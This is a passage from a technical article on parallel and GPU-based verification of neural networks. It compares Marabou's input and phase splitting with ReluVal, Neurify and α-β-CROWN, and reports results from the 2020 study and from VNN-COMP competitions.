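One remedy is to compare times only on queries that both solvers finished. This leaves out queries that only one of them solved, so it can understate the gain. Another remedy is to count every timeout as the full hour. Over all 300 digit-recognition queries, the sequential solver then takes 603,167 s and input splitting takes 770,966 s, or 28% longer. These totals have to combine SAT and UNSAT queries, since nobody knows the answer to a query that timed out.

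### The 2019 comparison with ReluVal

Marabou's developers published their first measurements of the parallel mode in 2019, when it split only input ranges. They ran the 180 ACAS Xu queries on four cores, with a one-hour limit for each query. ReluVal, the verifier that repeatedly bisects the input box, was generally faster, though Marabou did better on some queries. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more of the network-level reasoning that ReluVal used to tighten its bounds.

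As they increased the number of cores, Marabou gradually closed the gap, and on 64 cores it was faster than ReluVal on average. Both tools solved every query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

Marabou therefore gained more from extra cores than ReluVal did, but it needed many of them to catch up because it was slower with few cores. The comparison averages over all queries for each property, so it does not separate SAT from UNSAT queries. The averages also depend on how one counts the crashed runs.

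The developers observed that splitting could help even on a single core. The parts often took less total time than the original query because narrower input ranges gave tighter bounds. In those cases, the first factor in the formula above was greater than 1.

### The 680 queries of the 2020 study

The 2020 study added two kinds of image network to the 180 ACAS Xu queries. The first, TinyTaxiNet, helps an aircraft steer itself along a taxiway. It takes a small grayscale image from a camera on the aircraft and outputs the aircraft's distance from the center line and the error in its heading.

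Wu and colleagues used two versions of TinyTaxiNet. TinyTaxiNet1 has 2,048 input pixels and 128 ReLUs, and TinyTaxiNet2 has 128 input pixels and 176 ReLUs. For each version they wrote 100 queries, each testing whether small changes to the pixels of a training image can raise the predicted distance by at least 3 or 9 meters. The largest allowed change to a pixel was 0.004, 0.008 or 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.004 is about one brightness level. These queries check only for increases, so proving that the prediction can't be too low would take a second query.

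The other image networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST set. All three have 784 inputs and ten outputs:

- MNIST1 has 10 hidden layers of 10 neurons.
- MNIST2 has 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons.
- MNIST3 has 20 hidden layers of 20 neurons.

Wu and colleagues chose deep networks to make verification harder, although shallower ones can also recognize digits. Each of the 300 MNIST queries tests whether small pixel changes can make the network misclassify a given image as a specific wrong digit. The paper lists the allowed changes as 0.004, 0.008, 0.0016 and 0.0032. The last two are probably misprints for 0.016 and 0.032, since each value would then be double the one before.

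Each parallel run had eight cores and 64 GB of memory, and each sequential run had one core and 8 GB. Every run was limited to one hour of wall-clock time, so a parallel run could use up to eight hours of CPU time on a query, while a sequential run could use only one. The experiments do not show how many more queries the sequential solver would have solved in eight hours.

### Which kind of splitting solved more

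The table shows how many queries each method solved. "All techniques" means input splitting on ACAS Xu and phase splitting on the image networks, plus iterative propagation and the polarity rule for choosing a phase. Neurify also ran on eight cores.

| Networks (queries) | Sequential | Input splitting | Phase splitting | All techniques | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 | 172 |
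| TinyTaxiNet (200) | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 | 181 |
| MNIST (300) | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 | 180 |
| All (680) | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 | 533 |

On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved 34 more queries than the sequential solver, 25 of them on property 1. On MNIST it solved 54 fewer, despite having eight times as many cores. Phase splitting solved slightly fewer queries than input splitting on ACAS Xu but more than twice as many on MNIST.

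The loss on MNIST came entirely from UNSAT queries. Input splitting proved 78 of these, compared with 140 for the sequential solver, but it found more counterexamples (19 compared with 11). Searching several regions at once can lead to a solution sooner, even if no region is easier to search than the whole. UNSAT queries do not benefit from this, and halving the range of a few pixels barely makes them easier.

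The timeouts explain how eight cores can prove fewer queries than one. Suppose that every part of an MNIST3 query is as hard as the whole. The 2020 rule sets the first timeout at 40 s, so the eight initial parts time out together and produce 32 new parts, each with a timeout of 60 s. On eight cores, these take another 240 s. The next 128 parts take 1,440 s, at 90 s each. The fourth round has 512 parts with a timeout of 135 s, and the hour ends before the workers reach them all. No solver call can therefore run for more than 135 s. The sequential solver could spend the full hour on one call, and it proved 30 MNIST3 queries UNSAT in an average of 1,016 s each, while input splitting proved only 14.

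Polarity and iterative propagation added less than the choice of what to split on. Input splitting on ACAS Xu and phase splitting elsewhere would have solved 559 queries. The polarity rule for choosing a phase raised this to 566, iterative propagation alone to 562, and both together to 574. Marabou's total of solved queries was lower with iterative propagation than without it for about the first 500 s of the hour, and higher after that.

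Neurify solved 41 fewer queries than Marabou with all techniques enabled, but it was often much faster. It proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in an average of 11 s each, while Marabou proved 131 in an average of 410 s. Taking the better of the two tools' results on each query gave significantly more solved queries than Marabou alone, so a user with spare cores could run both.

### Speed-ups on matching sets of queries

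For some groups of queries, the sequential solver finished as many as the parallel versions, so their total times can be compared. The table gives wall-clock times in seconds, with the speed-up over the sequential solver in parentheses.

| Queries | Number solved | Sequential | Input splitting | Phase splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 3, UNSAT | 42 | 18,254 | 4,900 (3.7) | 4,569 (4.0) |
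| ACAS Xu property 4, UNSAT | 42 | 6,689 | 1,468 (4.6) | 2,205 (3.0) |
| ACAS Xu property 3, SAT | 3 | 9 | 10 (0.9) | 12 (0.8) |
| ACAS Xu property 4, SAT | 3 | 5 | 11 (0.5) | 12 (0.4) |
| TinyTaxiNet1, SAT | 11 | 1,168 | 1,579 (0.7) | 370 (3.2) |
| TinyTaxiNet2, SAT | 23 | 3,423 | 236 (14.5) | 63 (54) |

The figures for properties 3 and 4 are the most reliable, because every version solved all 45 queries for each property. On the UNSAT queries, input splitting was 3.7 and 4.6 times as fast on eight cores, which gives efficiencies of 47% and 57%. Wu and colleagues report only wall-clock times, so it is unclear whether the rest of the capacity went into extra work or was lost to idle workers. For property 4, the parallel runs averaged 35 s, close to the first timeout of 30 s. Many probably ended before any part timed out, so their length depended on the slowest of the eight initial parts.

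The solver's settings may account for some of the gain. Wu and colleagues mention symbolic bound tightening only among the settings for the parallel versions. If the sequential solver ran without it, the speed-up also includes the effect of tighter bounds.

Switching to a better algorithm gave a larger speedup than using eight cores. Sequential Marabou took 24,943 s to prove all 84 UNSAT queries for the two properties. Input splitting on eight cores reduced this to 6,368 s, while Neurify took 791 s, also on eight cores.

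Splitting did not help on the three SAT queries for each property, which took the sequential solver about 2 or 3 s each. Iterative propagation raised the total time for these easy queries from 10 to 91 s for property 3 and from 11 to 100 s for property 4.

### A speed-up larger than the number of cores

Phase splitting was 54 times as fast as the sequential solver on the SAT queries for TinyTaxiNet2, using eight times as many cores. The second factor in the formula above cannot exceed 8, so the rest of the gain must come from doing less work. The eight cores ran for 63 s, so they used at most 504 s of CPU time, less than a sixth of the sequential solver's 3,423 s.

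This can happen when the sequential solver starts on a part that contains no solution. Suppose it splits a query in two, spends 1,000 s refuting the first half, and then finds a solution in the second half after 10 s, for a total of 1,010 s. Two workers that start on both halves at once would finish in 10 s, which is 101 times as fast with one extra core. If the sequential solver had started with the second half, it would also have finished in 10 s, and the second worker would have saved no time.

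A single core can get much of this benefit by switching between the halves every few seconds, and would find the solution after about 20 s. The 2020 experiments did not include a comparison with split-and-conquer on one worker, which would have shown how much of a speed-up comes from the order of the search.

The figure of 54 may also depend on very few queries. The sequential solver's total of 3,423 s is less than the one-hour limit, so a single query could account for almost all of it. The two sets of 23 solved queries may also differ, because Neurify and Marabou with all techniques each found 24 SAT answers for this network. On TinyTaxiNet1, where every version found 11 SAT answers, phase splitting was only 3.2 times as fast.

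The speedup on UNSAT queries can also exceed the number of cores if the splits tighten the bounds enough to reduce the total work. This did not happen on ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4.

### Up to 1,000 cloud workers

Wu and colleagues also tested how split-and-conquer scales beyond one machine, using gg-Marabou to run subqueries as cloud functions. They chose five of the hardest UNSAT ACAS Xu queries that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores. They ran each query three times at each worker count tested, from 4 to 1,000, and took the median time to reduce the effect of variations in the network connection.

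The average running time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred, and leveled off only at a few minutes. The paper presents this as a line of constant slope, which on logarithmic axes means that each doubling of the workers reduces the time by the same factor. That factor may be less than two.

The sequence of timeouts probably explains part of the leveling off. With perfect scaling, a query that takes two hours on 4 workers would take 29 s on 1,000. But the first three timeouts in this experiment were 5, 7.5 and 11.25 s, so if one region of the query times out three times, almost 24 s pass before the solver starts on the parts it can finish, however many workers are free. Starting and coordinating the cloud functions also takes time.

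The test used conditions that favor splitting. All five queries were long-running, so there was enough work for many workers, and all involved networks with five inputs. Wu and colleagues used input splitting throughout and left the scaling of phase splitting to future work. The results therefore don't show that a thousand workers would help on an image network.

### Verifiers that use graphics processors

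Since 2020, the fastest verifiers have moved much of their search to GPUs. A GPU verifier such as α-β-CROWN keeps one search tree and computes bounds for many open subproblems at once, instead of giving each part of the query to a separate solver. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α-β-CROWN can batch up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

This requires a way to apply each subproblem's phase choices without solving a linear program. α-β-CROWN adds every chosen phase to the bound with an adjustable weight, β. In the running example, b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2, with x1 in [−2, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2]. Suppose the first ReLU is active, so b1 is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, b2 is then at most

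b2 + β·b1 = (1 + β)·x1 + (β − 1)·x2.

With β = 0, the largest value of this formula over the box is 3, the original bound. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2·x1, which is at most 2, the exact bound for this phase. Every choice of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β step by step and stop at any time. Each subproblem needs the same multiplications and additions with different numbers, which suits a GPU.

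The annual competition gives the most direct comparison between the two approaches. Each team chooses between cloud machines of equal cost, one with more CPU cores and one with a GPU. Wu and colleagues report in their description of Marabou 2.0 that Marabou came second overall in 2023 and scored highest among verifiers that ran only on CPUs.

Marabou last took part in VNN-COMP in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports that Marabou used split-and-conquer on 64 virtual cores without a GPU. It came third in the main track with 751 points and solved 1,394 queries. α-β-CROWN, on a machine with 32 virtual cores and a GPU, scored the maximum of 1,200 points and solved 2,285.

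The gap had other causes besides hardware. PyRAT, another verifier, came second that year with 1,760 solved queries on the same type of machine as Marabou. The organizers also recorded 403 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Marabou, without separating the two. The penalty for each incorrect result equaled the points for 15 correct answers, so the score depends on correctness as well as speed.

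*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not list Marabou among the tools, and Marabou did not take part in 2026 either. α-β-CROWN won both times. In 2026, the top eight of 13 tools all ran on the machine with a GPU, although one of them, NNV, used the GPU for only one of its methods. Vibecheck, a new GPU verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

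The next table gives the number of solved queries on ACAS Xu and three sets of image queries from the 2026 competition, as Ladner and colleagues report. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds once, without splitting. It ran without a GPU.

| Queries | α-β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 images (200) | 160 | 158 | 33 |
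| TinyImageNet images (200) | 177 | 178 | 35 |
| Challenging certified training (60) | 38 | 33 | 11 |

ACAS Xu is no longer a hard test. Three tools, including PyRAT, solved all 186 queries within 116 s each, whereas the best version of Marabou in 2020 solved 176 of 180 within an hour. These queries do not require a GPU. nnenum proved all 139 UNSAT queries on 64 virtual cores, although it made one error elsewhere in the set. About half the queries do not require splitting, since SuperSimple solved 92 of them. A speed-up averaged over the whole set therefore includes many queries that splitting cannot help much.

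The image networks in the competition are much larger than those from 2020. The TinyImageNet network has 3.6 million parameters, about 150 times as many as MNIST3. In the three image sets, SuperSimple found counterexamples but proved no queries UNSAT. Most of the proofs probably need splitting, though SuperSimple may also have run out of time without a GPU.

The last set in the table comes from networks trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 s per query, α-β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about these networks, and on 14% of the queries about the hardest network. The competition set includes a disproportionate number of the hard cases.

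Developers are also trying to reduce the number of subproblems. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that bounds usually improve as a verifier fixes more ReLUs along a path of the search tree. An ordinary verifier fixes one ReLU at a time and recomputes the bounds after each. Their method fixes several at once, taking larger and larger steps until the bounds prove the subproblem safe. It then searches backwards for the earliest point on the path where they do, because a proof higher in the tree covers more cases. On 500 queries about MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with two recent tools.

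### Dividing the network across GPUs

A GPU verifier needs enough memory for the network and for the formulas that bound its neurons. Splitting the query doesn't remove this requirement, because every subproblem still uses the whole network. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead tested two ways of dividing the network between two GPUs.

In the first method, each GPU stores and computes half of each layer. This reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with one very wide hidden layer. In deeper networks, however, the method uses plain interval bounds for some hidden neurons to avoid sending data between the GPUs. The final bounds remain valid but are much looser, differing from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792 on a six-layer MNIST network.

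In the second method, each GPU stores half of the weights but temporarily collects the full weights of each layer when it needs them. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers. The saving is smaller during a search with many subproblems, because the verifier also stores adjustable values for each neuron, which take up more memory than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing these values between GPUs next.
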